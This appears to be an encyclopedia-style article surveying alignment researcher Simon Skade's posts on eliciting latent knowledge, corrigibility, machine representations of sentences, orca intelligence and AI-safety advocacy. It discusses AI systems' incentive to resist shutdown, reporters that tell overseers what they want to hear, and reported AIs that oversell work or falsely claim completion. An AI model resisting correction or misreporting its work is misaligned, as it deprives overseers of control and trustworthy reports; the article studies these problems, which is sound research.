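# Simon Skade's writing on agent foundations and alignment research strategy

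## From 2022: eliciting what an AI knows and keeping it correctable

Simon Skade is an AI alignment researcher who posts as Towards_Keeperhood. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, including systems more capable than their builders. Skade writes mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical alignment research.

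Skade says he did alignment research from February 2022 to August 2025. He won $10,000 in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. He also attended MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for people entering the field, and two rounds of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and then worked independently. He spent some time on ontology identification, the task of finding which parts of an AI's internal picture of the world correspond to things people have words for. He then spent longer studying minds before turning to governance and advocacy.

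He calls his research "mostly non-prosaic". Prosaic alignment takes today's machine-learning methods as given and tries to make the systems built with them behave well. Agent foundations, where Skade started, is theoretical research on what goals, beliefs and agency are, in the hope that people can understand an advanced AI before they build it. His early comments on the Effective Altruism Forum give his reasons. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, to differ a lot from current systems, so he thought work on aligning current ones "won't be that useful". He thought academia would make this worse, because researchers who must publish will pick subproblems they can finish. He also stated flatly that "AGI won't run on transformers", the kind of neural network behind language models, though he allowed that some principles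 learned from them would probably carry over.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the standard example of ELK. A diamond sits in a vault, and an AI operates complex controls that can spring traps on a robber. People want to train the AI to tell them whether the robber took the diamond, but they check on the vault through cameras, which the robber or the AI may tamper with.

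The usual setup has two parts, a predictor and a reporter. The predictor learns from a lot of sensor data to forecast what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. To forecast well, it has to keep track of what happens in the vault, including when someone steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. Its internal state then contains the information that the diamond is gone, even though the video it predicts still shows the diamond. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. People train it on questions they can answer themselves.

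Two different reporters get full marks in that training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor tracks the diamond and reads the answer from it. The human simulator gives the answer a person would give after looking at the evidence. The two agree on every example that people have labelled correctly. They disagree about the taped photograph, but the photograph also fools the people writing the labels, so a label from that case would reward the wrong answer.

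Ordinary language models show the same gap between truth and training target. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* considers a model that is given a text about breaking a mirror and completes it with seven years of bad luck. The model has made no mistake, since its task was to predict how texts end. Rewarding answers that people judge true moves the target closer to truth, but only to the extent that the judges' beliefs are correct.

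The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the contest, limited the problem to questions with an unambiguous answer that the model knows. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* still called it unsolved "in the worst case" because, for every training strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the model would answer badly despite knowing better. ARC left open whether such situations arise in practice. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, ARC intends to use ELK when training an AI on how much people like the actions it proposes. Ordinary training on human feedback is enough if the overseers know everything the model knows, so ELK is for cases where they don't.

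ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* puts Skade's among the proposals to train a reporter "that is useful to an auxiliary AI". This idea is attractive because a second AI, given some task in the vault, should do better with the predictor's real information than with a guard's mistaken impression. But the answers only have to help the second AI, so a reporter could pass on useful information in some quirk of wording and still tell the guard that the diamond is safe. ARC sorted the proposals into families and had counterexamples for the main ones. It did not publish every submission, and the list of Skade's LessWrong posts, which starts in May 2022, contains no contest entry, so ARC's one-line category is the public record of what he proposed.

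### What the reporter lacks

The first post on that list, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, appeared on 21 May 2022. Skade wrote it to correct a misreading that he said he had once shared. On that misreading, the human simulator *wants* to look good to people, and the task is to give it a more honest objective.

Skade asks the reader to set the predictor aside and imagine an AI trained only on questions that people can answer, paired with correct answers. He thinks that if the data contain no errors, the AI is more likely to learn to work out the answer than to predict what people think. Predicting what people think is less simple than it sounds, because the AI still has to learn to reason like a human and then take an extra step. With real data, which are full of human biases, he expects the balance to shift towards predicting people. Whichever objective the AI has, it will fail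 on a question far beyond human ability, because nothing in its training could have taught it the answer.

That is why ELK needs a predictor. Sensor data are not limited to what people can label, so a predictor can learn things about the world that no person knows, and a reporter that looks answers up in it might stay correct on questions nobody can answer. But the predictor may be huge and may use concepts foreign to people. Translating from it could then be harder than answering human-level questions directly, and in that case training will favour a reporter that reasons for itself. The human simulator is one such reporter, and others reason in less human ways but fail for the same reason. Skade therefore argues that a solution must produce a reporter with the right structure, meaning one that draws its answers from the predictor. He thinks it need not install a particular objective, at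 least as a first step, though he grants that this may also be necessary.

This useful correction explains why appeals to "honesty" don't help much with ELK. But the argument about hard questions assumes an AI that learns only from the labelled pairs. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone grades its answers, so it may well know things its graders don't. Such a model already contains something like a predictor, and the ELK problem returns because its answers may not draw on that knowledge.

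Skade mentions an important further obstacle only in a parenthesis. A predictor that models a guarded vault also models what the guards believe, and those beliefs may be easier to translate than the full state of the vault. A reporter that looks up the guards' beliefs has the structure he asks for, but it will still report that the diamond is safe when the guards wrongly believe it is. The reporter also has to find the predictor's representation of the diamond itself, which is the problem of ontology identification.

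The post drew one reply, from a reader who called it "a neat post on a subtle frame-shift" and regretted that it hadn't received more votes. Nobody addressed Skade's question whether others, Paul Christiano of ARC in particular, used "human simulator" as narrowly as he did.

By 2025 researchers were also working on an easier version of ELK, in which a method must recover a model's beliefs in typical cases without correct labels. The worst-case version remained unsolved.

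### Corrigibility and the exchange with Koen Holtman

Knowing that an AI has gone wrong helps only if people can then change it or switch it off. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let them do so. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, thinks this is difficult to achieve. Being shut down would make an AI less likely to reach almost any goal, so a capable AI has a reason to prevent it. In 2014 MIRI proposed looking for AIs that would reliably cooperate with their programmers even though their goals were not yet quite right.

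In November 2022 the organisers of AI Alignment Awards announced prizes of up to $100,000 for progress on two problems, one of which was the shutdown problem. Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, replied in the comments that the technical side of corrigibility was "mostly solved by now, even for AGI". He thought the open problem was policy, meaning how to force companies to use the methods even when it costs them money.

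He cited *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), which constructs a safety layer for utility-maximising agents of any strength and uses a detailed mathematical model to prove that the layer counteracts their incentive to resist changes to their goals. The list of papers he posted in the thread also covered agents that stop and ask a supervisor when unsure, short-sighted agents, systems that are safe because they are not agents, and Stuart Armstrong's indifference methods, which adjust an agent's rewards so that it has nothing to gain or lose from being switched off. He acknowledged a weakness in another entry, since an AI that defers to people because it is still learning what they want becomes less corrigible as it learns. In response to MIRI's pessimism, he pointed out that its corrigibility paper proves only that one approach fails.

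Skade replied in late November or early December 2022. He was sceptical, but said he could not yet clearly define what he was sceptical of. He saw the problem as "shaping consequentialist optimization in a corrigible way", where consequentialist reasoning means searching for actions that reach a goal rather than carrying out fixed patterns. He therefore thought that making an AI safe by making it a non-agent missed the core of the problem. He suspected that Holtman's other methods would produce either agents that could do nothing new and impressive, or agents that could but "might still kill us all".

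His example was a gigantic transformer trained on all human knowledge. He argued that it would fail if asked to "solve quantum gravity" (reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity), though it might do almost everything else people can do. All the optimisation happens during training and none when the question is asked, so the transformer could answer only if training had already encoded the solution in the network. Training on physics papers alone almost certainly wouldn't do that. Skade added that the transformer might succeed if it could query itself repeatedly to find better prompts, or turn feedback on its attempts into further training and try many times. But then it would be searching towards a goal, and the problem of corrigibility would return.

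Holtman agreed with most of this. He wrote that many useful tasks do need some form of optimisation and that, depending on definitions, he might even agree with Yudkowsky that corrigibility is "anti-natural" to consequentialist reasoning. He used "non-consequentialist" for something subtler, which he set out in his later paper on counterfactual planning. Holtman explained elsewhere that the agents in that paper do maximise utility, but inside a "pretend/counterfactual world model". If an agent plans for an imaginary world in which the off switch does nothing, none of its plans will include guarding the switch, which still works in the real world. Holtman asked Skade by whose consequences, "in what world exactly", one should judge such an agent's conduct.

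Skade's objection therefore applies to the non-agents on Holtman's list but not to the counterfactual planner, which can search as hard as anyone likes. Another reader, who had read less than half of the 2019 paper, raised a better objection. This reader took the paper to solve corrigibility in a toy problem, and thought the hard part was how a training procedure produces a particular model. Holtman answered that his later papers spell out the machine-learning version, and that until an AGI exists, both optimists and pessimists are speculating about how hard it will be to correct. His own optimism rested partly on regulators banning dangerous designs. Neither answer fully resolves the worry, because a designer who wants an AI to plan as if the switch did nothing must first find the switch in the AI's learned picture of the world, which is the same difficulty as in the diamond problem.

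Skade said he would likely read the paper, but the thread ends before he gives a verdict on it. He also expected to publish a post within a month clarifying his view of corrigibility, which does not appear in his list.

### Quantum gravity after the reasoning models

The two predictions in Skade's example have fared differently. The prediction that a transformer would fail without any search remains largely untested, because few people now use one that way on a hard problem. It was also less clear-cut than it looked in 2022, because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and reads what it has already written, so it can work through intermediate steps even when nobody updates its weights.

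The exception describes how the strongest systems now work. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, are language models trained to write long chains of attempts, checks and corrections before they answer. In July 2025, experimental models of this kind from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They worked at length on each problem, much as Skade said a transformer would have to. AI systems have since settled some open questions in mathematics as well. Skade's low opinion of transformers has held up much worse than the exception. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a theory of quantum gravity also has to match nature.

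None of this shows that such systems resist correction. Skade's definition of consequentialist reasoning is broad enough to include a chess program, which people can easily switch off. An AI that searches for plans would resist correction only if it also knew about its operators and its off switch and took them into account when planning. Skade recognized this gap and told Holtman that needing some consequentialism did not mean needing so much that people could no longer shut the AI down.

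In later comments, written by May 2025, Skade imagines a successor to the protein-modelling system AlphaFold that has never seen text and reasons only about protein interactions. It could be very powerful in its field without ever thinking about the people in charge of it. He considers that ideal but doubts that anyone yet understands enough to make such a narrow reasoner do something impressive. For a general reasoner, he expects trained-in good behaviour to act as a constraint that a strongly optimising AI will get around, so the wish to stay correctable has to be part of what the AI optimises for. That wish is hard to specify. If one multiplies a score for finishing the task by a score for how far the operators remain in control, he suspects that the highest results will come from outcomes nobody wants.

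The same comments contain his clearest test of a solution, which is whether correction still works when the AI's main goal has come out wrong. An AI that defers because it wants to learn human preferences fails this test, since an error in that aim would also remove the deference. Indifference methods may do better, but *Consequentialism & corrigibility* counts them as only partial progress, because an indifferent agent would have no reason to repair its off switch if it broke.

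Holtman has since narrowed his claim. He wrote that whether corrigibility is solved depends on the kind of corrigibility and the meaning of "solved", and that he might agree it is unsolved in some of these senses. Funders still treat it as open. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) offers more than $100,000 in prizes for work done that year, and warns that research presenting corrigibility too optimistically is less likely to get money.

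## 2024 to August 2025: studying minds and asking who could solve alignment

After some time in agent foundations, which starts from definitions and idealised agents, Skade moved to what he calls "a more sciency agenda", in which he also studied concrete observations about minds. Most of these came from language and linguistics, some from psychology and neuroscience, and some from tracking his own thoughts while he solved problems. He wanted to learn how to build AIs that are more "understandable and pointable". Builders can point an AI at a goal, such as guarding the diamond in the ELK vault, if they can identify that goal among the concepts the AI already uses.

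His profile describes this change without arguing for it at length. The reason is probably that a theory of ideal agents explains little about how a real mind divides the world into concepts, while sentences provide plenty of evidence about this, because a speaker relies on the listener to rebuild a whole thought from a few words.

### One sentence in logical notation

In *Introduction to Representing Sentences as Logical Statements*, Skade (2025) supposes that when people hear a sentence, their minds turn it into something like a logical statement and then draw inferences from it. He proposes a notation for such statements that builds on predicate logic, which expresses facts by attaching predicates to objects, as in `speaks(Alice, French)`. He leaves aside how a mind gets from the sentence to the statement.

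One of his examples is "Alice bought a cookie". He first records that a purchase was under way:

`[t1, t2]: buying(Alice, Cookie, Seller)`

`Cookie` and `Seller` name one particular cookie and one particular seller, and the bracket at the front limits the statement to the time between t1 and t2. This is not yet enough, because Alice could be in the middle of buying a cookie and find that she has no money. Skade therefore adds the connective `CAUSES`, which links one statement to another, and lists what the purchase brought about by t2. Alice became poorer by the price of the cookie:

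`wealth[Alice, t2] = wealth[Alice, t2-ε] - price[Cookie]`

Here ε is a very short time, so the line compares her wealth just before and just after the deal. A matching line makes the seller richer by the same amount. Finally Alice owns the cookie and the seller does not. (Skade's formula has a bracket in the wrong place here, so that read literally it only rules out that both of them own it.)

The notation states that money moved, that ownership changed, and that the buying caused both, all of which the English verb leaves the listener to infer. It has no object called "the purchase", unlike the usual approach in formal semantics, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson and would posit an event *e*, say that *e* is a buying, and attach Alice and the cookie to it. Skade thinks events are ways of organising facts that people could state without them. Skade restates "The meeting lasted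 2 hours" as the claim that the team was meeting from t1 to t2 and that t2 minus t1 is two hours.

He finds no direct translation for some sentences, such as "The Nazis lost WW2". For "John won the tournament" he can only offer something about John's rank in a results table, and he counts this example as some evidence against his framework. He also finds that a sentence needs to contain another sentence only in a few kinds of case, such as causes, probabilities and verbs like "believe" and "want". This made language look less unwieldy to him than before.

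The largest gap for alignment is that Skade has not yet said how to interpret "want". A computer using his notation could also infer that Socrates is mortal without knowing what a man is. He calls this the grounding problem and puts it on a long list of further work.

The main objection, from a commenter called cubefox, concerns names such as `Table342`, which Skade uses for one particular table. In standard logic, such a name must refer to exactly one thing. But a belief about a table stays the same whether there is one table, none (the believer is hallucinating) or two that look alike. So a formula for the belief cannot contain the table's name. Cubefox would use names only for what is inside the mind, and descriptions for everything else. "This apple is green" would then mean roughly that some apple is green and is causing my present experience.

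Skade first answered that minds do keep track of each apple as a separate object. After two more rounds he conceded that his system can create an object for something that turns out not to exist or to be several things, and that he had no procedure for correcting the mistake. He thought such a procedure was feasible, and that a few mismatches were tolerable as long as most of the map fits the world. He is probably right about a model of how people think, but mismatches matter more for an AI with a goal. If the goal refers to a particular diamond and the AI discovers that the diamond never existed, the goal no longer gives it any guidance.

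Another reader, JBlack, was surprised that so long a post never mentioned Lojban, an artificial language whose whole grammar is built around logical statements.

### Einstein and sudden gains in capability

An agenda this ambitious needs very able people, and Skade had written earlier that alignment calls for "Einstein-like reasoning". He and a co-author had also discussed Einstein in May 2024, in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, which argues that an AI's abilities could jump even if it plays no part in improving itself.

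The argument's first premise is that Einstein achieved a great deal. In 1905, while working full-time in the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived E=mc². The second premise is that he was only a bit better than the other leading physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections. If both are true, a small gain in intelligence around his level can produce a very large gain in what a mind achieves.

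A third premise is that it took little to produce Einstein, whose brain had the ordinary human design and did not need three times the training of a normal physics professor's. The difference must lie in what the post calls hyperparameters, by analogy with the settings engineers choose before training a neural network. Skade and his co-author compare a step from 5.4 to 6.4 standard deviations above the human average with a doubling of training compute. The doubling looks like the bigger change, yet they are not sure it would turn a transformer from a great physics professor into an Einstein. Either abilities start to cascade around genius level, or brains gain more from small changes than transformers do.

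They conclude that forecasts based on computing power could miss a sudden rise. They ask AI companies to monitor how fast performance improves during training, stop and audit when it improves unusually fast, and be especially careful with new architectures. They still think it plausible that self-improvement will matter more.

The best reply in the comments accepts the facts about Einstein but explains them differently. Evolution did little to select for skill at abstract physics, so most human brains are badly tuned for it, and Einstein's happened to be tuned well. On this view, most people resemble a strong language model fine-tuned only for finding food and raising children. Developers deliberately tune AI models for abstract reasoning, so they can't expect a similar easy gain, and Einstein's example is no reason to expect a jump in AI ability.

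This is a serious problem for the argument, because the third premise depends on brains having been well tuned before Einstein. The post considers a related possibility in a footnote, that evolution held back certain kinds of intelligence because very reflective people had fewer children. It answers that Einstein still stood far above others who were presumably held back just as little. But another commenter pointed out that the tuning explanation also leaves room for surprises, because somebody might tune a fairly ordinary AI for a task that nobody had thought of tuning for.

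Another reader asked whether Einstein's output measures intelligence. Someone slightly ahead of everyone else would reach undiscovered physics first, so getting there first shows only a relative advantage. This seems right, and it weakens the first premise. The post is also unclear about what "intelligence" means. If it means quality of insight, Einstein was far ahead and the second premise is false. If it means something closer to raw mental power, his lead may have been small, but then the hyperparameters did not change much either.

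*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* keeps a milder version of this claim, in which gradual progress produces sudden results without any cascade. It models the chance of success at a task as an S-shaped curve in ability. Going from almost no chance to 1% or 5% on a hard problem can matter a lot, because with enough attempts somebody will solve it.

### What Terence Tao might lack

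Yudkowsky argued in his essay *AGI Ruin* that companies and funders should not expect to solve alignment by hiring the best mathematicians. People who become famous as geniuses usually work in fields where they quickly find out whether a result is good, and they may do much worse without that feedback. In *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, posted on 7 April 2025, Skade takes this as probably true and asks whether training could fix it. Skade uses Tao, one of the most gifted living mathematicians, as an example of such people. The post is about worlds in which alignment is hard, where the easiest route probably involves inventing a new kind of AI.

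Skade separates two clusters of ability. The first, which he calls IQ, covers a large working memory, fast and accurate operations on its contents, pattern recognition and precise long-term memory. The second is "consistency of world model". People who have it build deep models over years and notice even tiny inconsistencies in them. They choose good concepts, find the crux of a problem and adjust their beliefs by about the right amount in response to evidence. He puts Tao and John von Neumann at the top for IQ, and Einstein and perhaps Yudkowsky at the top for consistency.

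Very roughly, IQ helps people come up with ideas, and consistency helps them recognise which are good. Skade thinks recognising good ideas is the current bottleneck in alignment, but suspects the field also needs more ideas. He guesses that in worlds where alignment is hard, even another Einstein would be far too slow to solve it within twenty years.

He hopes people can learn part of the second ability, and lists habits such as noticing one's own confusion, holding off on proposing solutions and making quick numerical estimates. These techniques may work by drawing on IQ, so he guesses that after thorough training von Neumann would have been far more competent than Einstein. He then asks alignment researchers whether a motivated, trustworthy twenty-year-old Tao with Yudkowsky among his mentors would make much more progress than anyone has so far, and how much of what researchers do well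 is learnable.

The question drew only two comments. One commenter argued that wisdom does more than check what intelligence produces. A wise person also generates different plans that avoid side effects and don't push the available checks beyond their limits. The commenter suspected that wisdom has more to do with personality, skill or culture than with IQ. They added that very clever people who work on the wrong thing may not have realised they can use their cleverness to decide what to work on.

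That last point favours Skade's hope, since it describes something a mentor could teach. But the experiment would be hard to judge. The bottleneck Skade describes is that few people can tell good alignment work from bad, and those same people would have to decide whether the trained mathematician had succeeded.

### The orca hypothesis

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Skade considered whether orcas, given an education comparable to a person's, might be better than people at abstract problems. He planned to teach some of them a language and tried to persuade a facility with captive orcas to let him do it. In his posts, he connects this only loosely to alignment, as a long shot at reducing the risk from AI by finding more intelligence to apply to research.

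*Considerations on orca intelligence*, from December 2024, sets out the evidence. Orcas have about 43 billion neurons in the cortex, compared with about 21 billion in humans. An orca takes in about fifty times as many calories a day as a person, so a large brain uses relatively little of its energy. Orcas also hunt with learned techniques. For example, a family may pretend to give up on a seal while one member stays behind to catch it when it comes out. In the 1980s, the researcher Louis Herman and his colleagues taught bottlenose dolphins, close relatives of orcas, to tell "hoop fetch ball" from "ball fetch hoop". Skade considered this the most impressive display of grammar by any animal.

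Skade estimated a 45% chance that the average orca's intellectual potential is no lower than two standard deviations (SD) below the human average, and a 20% chance that it is at least six SD above that average. About one person in a billion would reach the six-SD level if human intelligence followed a normal curve.

The second number was much too high for the evidence. Skade and a friend had scored several species by their behaviour and plotted the scores against cortical neuron count. The scores correlated well with neuron count, but Skade noted that humans, whom he had left out, would have sat far above the trend. So neuron count fails to explain the one clear case of high intelligence, yet it was the main reason to expect high intelligence in orcas. He also knew that captive orcas learn tricks no faster than dolphins, and often a little slower, though he thought they might be less motivated.

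Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments with a numerical estimate. Among people, brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, and one standard deviation (SD) of brain size is about 12%. Doubling brain size is therefore an increase of about six SD, which would predict a 1.8 SD increase in IQ. He lowered this to 1.2 because part of the correlation is probably not causal. He then subtracted 4 SD for everything else that makes human brains better at research, which put orcas 2.8 SD below the human average. Allowing for his uncertainty and for how unimpressive wild orcas look, he gave a 1% chance that they exceed people by more than four SD.

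Skade objected that one cannot apply a correlation within a species to a comparison between species. Evolution adapts the parts of a brain to work together at the species' typical brain size, so they work together slightly less well in a person with an unusually large brain, but not in a species that has long had large brains. This is a reasonable objection to the 1.2 figure, but it gives no reason to expect anything like plus six.

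*I changed my mind about orca intelligence*, posted on 18 March 2025, gives a less than 1% chance that orcas are at +6 standard deviations in intelligence and a 2% chance that they are at +4. Skade still thought it fairly likely that they are near human level.

His first reason was that he had been imagining individual brilliant orcas with no education. If the average orca were that intelligent, each would grow up in a society of such orcas, which would accumulate knowledge and teach it well even without writing. He would expect such a society to do something striking. He would also expect it to avoid inbreeding, but the southern resident orcas of the Pacific coast are a small, fairly closed population with little genetic diversity.

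He also learned that these southern residents eat mostly chinook salmon and are somewhat undernourished, while their northern neighbours also catch chum and other fish. The southern orcas seemed unable to reinvent the northern techniques or arrange to learn them, though Skade acknowledged that those fish may simply be easier to catch in northern waters. Greenblatt's estimate then shifted his view a little further, mainly by making him doubt that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is far larger than the differences among people.

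The argument about societies is less decisive than Skade makes it sound. Human hunter-gatherers had hands and still went a very long time without doing much that an outside observer would have found striking. But he had started from a claim of abilities far above human level, and even ordinary failures are evidence against that.

Skade found it "sorta suspicious" that he thought of the counterarguments only after dropping the project at the end of January. He had spent about four and a half weeks learning about orcas and three trying to organise the experiment. He had spent another five weeks on the technical side, but did not consider them wasted because the work taught him about language, which he found about as useful for agent foundations as his previous best plan. He also drew the lesson for thinking about AI that, to predict what another intelligent mind will do, one should imagine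 being in its position and use one's full intelligence.

Skade posted *An alternative approach to superbabies* on 5 November 2024. The title refers to proposals to use genetics to produce far more intelligent people. A commenter who had criticised the plan under that post repeated the criticism under the retraction, arguing that accumulating knowledge takes a culture and that 50,000 orcas scattered around the globe are too few to build one.

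### Leaving alignment research to AI

If people are too slow and orcas cannot help, AI might do the research itself. In early 2025 *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discussed one way this could fail, which is that AI produces "slop", work that looks plausible but is wrong. The post describes attempts to use AI on technical problems that yielded proofs which, on close reading, assumed what they were supposed to prove. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had described a possible result in which a company asks its AI for a solution to alignment, adopts one that only looks right, and speeds up the AI's self-improvement before anybody notices.

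In a comment on *Anti-Slop Interventions*, Steve Byrnes, who works on alignment and neuroscience, asked why an AI that produces slop would be able to improve itself, since its ideas for self-improvement should be slop too. Skade answered in *All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies* that "you can speed up AI capabilities much easier while being sloppy" than you can come up with good alignment ideas. Byrnes replied that he saw no difference between an AI that produces slop and a weak AI.

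Skade has the stronger argument in this exchange, though his comment leaves out the mechanism. An engineer can try many careless ideas for making a model more capable, measure the results and keep the few that work. Nobody can similarly measure whether a plan will keep a much more intelligent system under control, and if the plan fails, there may be no second attempt. This difference does not hold for all alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that much of it is empirical and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Skade's claim is therefore strongest for conceptual research, the kind he did himself.

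In his comments from that period, he also distinguished between two kinds of conceptual work. He expected AI to become extremely good at proving theorems, but he was more pessimistic about it finding good formal representations of ideas, meaning the definitions needed to state a theorem.

The first half came true within two years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, which rules out circular reasoning. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann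 Hypothesis*.

The proof is much weaker evidence on formal representations. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century and a half on what the hypothesis states, so Claude did not have to find the right question. A proof of that difficulty may well need new concepts, which would count against Skade's pessimism, but Alpöge also guided the approach. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alignment has no agreed statement to start from. People still disagree about what "corrigible" should mean, and even a correct proof would not protect anyone if it relied on a bad definition.

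The same distinction had come up in mathematics earlier in the year. On Mo Putera's page of short LessWrong posts, readers discussed a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro that Jared Lichtman, an expert on the problem, considered worthy of "The Book", the imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Someone pointed out that inventing definitions and formalisms is also a very important part of mathematicians' research. The proof's elegance suggests that AI has some taste for good ideas, at least once somebody has posed the problem.

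AI work without a checker looked worse. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported in 2026 that AIs often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This also counts against Byrnes's view that AIs produce slop only because they are too weak, because AI systems were passing off careless work on other tasks in the same year that they became strong enough to settle famous conjectures. However, Redwood was describing AI models in general, not the one behind the Riemann proof.

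Skade expected AI to struggle with a task close to his own. In a note he added to the post on logical statements, he called a good representation of abstract thoughts "a core priority" for further work. That problem was still open when he stopped doing alignment research in August 2025.

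## October 2025 to January 2026: stopping the race and training good values

By autumn 2025 Skade thought too little time was left for research to solve alignment, so he turned to advocacy, hoping to make international coordination on AI more likely. His first post after the change is about how people worried about AI should divide their effort. The next three explain why he expects training to produce AIs with the wrong values.

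### Camps and plans

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, divided people who work on AI safety into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). People in Camp A think superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, is inevitable, and want their own company or country to build it first and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it.

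Skade replied on 24 October 2025 with *Plan 1 and Plan 2*. He thought Tegmark's question was counterproductive and preferred to divide the work into two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, put humanity on a better course and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. (He sometimes writes "Plan A" for Plan 1.) People who expect a race to end in catastrophe tend to work on Plan 1, and people who think a treaty is unrealistic tend to work on Plan 2, but either group can want the other to succeed.

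He also thinks Plan 2 gets so much more money than Plan 1 that even people who place more hope in Plan 2 should expect extra funding to do more good in Plan 1. He gives no figures, and neither does the person who shared Tegmark's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, who complained that most of that movement's money goes to Camp A. It is plausible that Plan 2 gets more money, since AI companies pay for safety work on their own systems and have little reason to pay for a campaign to stop them.

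The implications of the gap depend on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan 2 has twenty times the budget of Plan 1, and that each doubling of a plan's budget improves the odds of a good outcome by an amount fixed for that plan. An extra dollar then does more for Plan 1, unless doubling Plan 2's budget would help more than twenty times as much as doubling Plan 1's. Someone who considers a treaty nearly impossible could still believe it would help that much more.

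Skade asked anyone who thought that success on Plan 1 would be harmful to explain why. The comparison had to be with what happens by default if countries don't coordinate, rather than with an ideal alternative such as cooperating later with the help of smarter AIs. A serious objection of this kind appeared in 2026, in response to a different plan, Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power and software pile up during a pause. More and more projects could then produce superintelligence very quickly, so each has a reason to cheat before another does. If the deal breaks down, the race will be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Skade had asked about a pause that succeeds, but whether to push for one also depends on the chance that it collapses.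 Forethought grants that this downside is small for people who are very pessimistic about the default path, as Skade is.

### Status, sincerity and the need for geniuses

Skade wanted to know why so many people in AI safety would not even say in public that Plan 1 would be good. They could easily have done so by signing that month's statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. He attributes part of their reluctance to status. Some people, whom he calls Type 3, want to be the ones who build superintelligence and have persuaded themselves that they must get there first because they will be the most careful. Type 2 people, who sincerely want to help and ended up on Plan 2, often belong to the same communities and pick up the same reluctance. He admits that this is a spectrum. He objects to Tegmark's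 question because making people choose a side pushes the sincere ones closer to the status-driven ones.

Some readers doubted that the plans are as compatible as Skade says. One argued that people who are confident about alignment, and aren't trying to stop the race, will want to go faster. Skade answered that they could still give money to those who are trying to stop it. Another reader said that if many safety experts work only on technical problems, opponents of a pause can cite them as proof that the risks are manageable. This objection is better because it applies even to people with entirely sincere motives. But opponents can't cite technical researchers who publicly support a pause in this way, so the objection also strengthens Skade's case for signing.

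Most of the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* was about motives. One commenter listed ten biases that might lead people to Plan 2, including the desire for wealth, the fear of looking weird to friends and the inability to do nothing. The commenter thought the wish to feel important and in control probably mattered more than money, and that offering people with this wish something important to do might be easier than ridding them of it.

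A second commenter objected to treating these people as sincere. This commenter argued that anyone whom funders and regulators treat as an expert, and who says safe AGI is achievable, owes strong critics a public defence, and that saying one doesn't share the critics' intuitions is not "a respectable position". The first commenter replied that some people follow every step of the argument and still don't accept parts of it. They may doubt that a rapid jump to superintelligence is likely, think that an AI would need to be only slightly kind to leave people the solar system, or fear that a long pause would become unstable.

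The first commenter had talked to such people, which is better evidence than a guess about their motives, though it comes only from those willing to talk. Skade's account also gives no way to tell sincere supporters of Plan 2 from status-driven ones, since both may decline to sign for reasons that sound the same. He said in the thread that he wasn't trying to reach the status-driven people, and in the post he offered to spend hours comparing views with sincere supporters. He had studied Paul Christiano's arguments closely three years earlier and still didn't see how they justified such a low probability of doom in a race.

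The commenter who had listed the biases also hoped to make alignment research so clear that safety staff at AI companies could see what needed doing. Skade called this extremely unrealistic. He valued techniques for thinking better about confusing problems, but wrote, "I still think it takes geniuses". He thought even Wentworth and Byrnes, whom he counts as special geniuses, had misunderstood the problem when they tried to tackle corrigibility. He acknowledged partly cherry-picking these examples. He still thought it was worth trying to train brilliant young people, the idea behind his post about Terence Tao, but expected this to take too long without a ban on superintelligence. The commenter thought the work needs a lot of raw talent, but was unsure whether good researchers could learn to reach the required level.

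### How an AI comes to have goals

On 22 December 2025 Skade posted *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations*, which began a series meant to give readers enough technical understanding to judge the situation for themselves. Its intended readers include people in AI governance. Skade thought other introductions presented the difficulties of alignment as disconnected pieces and left readers unable to tell whether a proposed solution was good enough.

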